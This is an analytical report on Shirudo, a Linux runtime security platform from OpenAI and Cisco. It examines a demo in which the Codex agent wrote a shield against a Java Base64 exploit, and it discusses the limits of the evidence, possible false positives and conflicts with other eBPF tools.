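OpenAI announced Shirudo on 23 November 2026 with a test on Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. The exploit sends malicious input to Java's decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield that checks the input before decoding. The team attached it to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a search server, and tried the exploit. The shield rejected the input, and Elasticsearch kept running.

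The kernel's verifier seems to have played no part in this. The shield consisted of Java bytecode, according to Isovalent, the Cisco company behind much of Shirudo (cited in Cybernews, *OpenAI, Cisco free Linux shield could mean trouble for cybersec start-ups*). Shirudo changes an application's own code when eBPF can't deal with a flaw effectively (Linuxiac, *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform*). Ordinary processes outside the kernel verify such Java packages, and Java loads them when it starts (Bisi, 2026, *Shirudo*). That doesn't quite match OpenAI's account of a shield attached to a running process, so the test may have used another route.

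The best-known example of an agent-written shield is therefore weak evidence about agents and the eBPF verifier, and the detectors are better evidence. Without the verifier, the other gates also have to catch more errors, including methods that never end, because Java's own bytecode checks allow them.

An input check can also reject legitimate input. Some email software breaks Base64 text into lines of 76 characters, so a check that rejected every character outside the Base64 alphabet would block these messages along with the malicious input. The trial would reveal this if such messages arrived while it ran. OpenAI reports that the shield blocked the attack but does not say how many legitimate requests it let through or refused.

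Nobody outside the project appears to have repeated the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* notes that the builders designed and ran it themselves, and quotes Isovalent as saying that the mitigation "appears to be effective". Bisi, who writes as an outside practitioner, had tried only Isovalent's guided exercise, not a real deployment. The software is a pre-release that needs a specially patched kernel.

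Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that Cilium's eBPF networking won't start on a machine where Shirudo enforces its rules, and that the security tools Tetragon and Falco can't load their eBPF programs there either. The likely reason is the rule about signed loaders, so a program that passes the verifier can still be refused on these machines.
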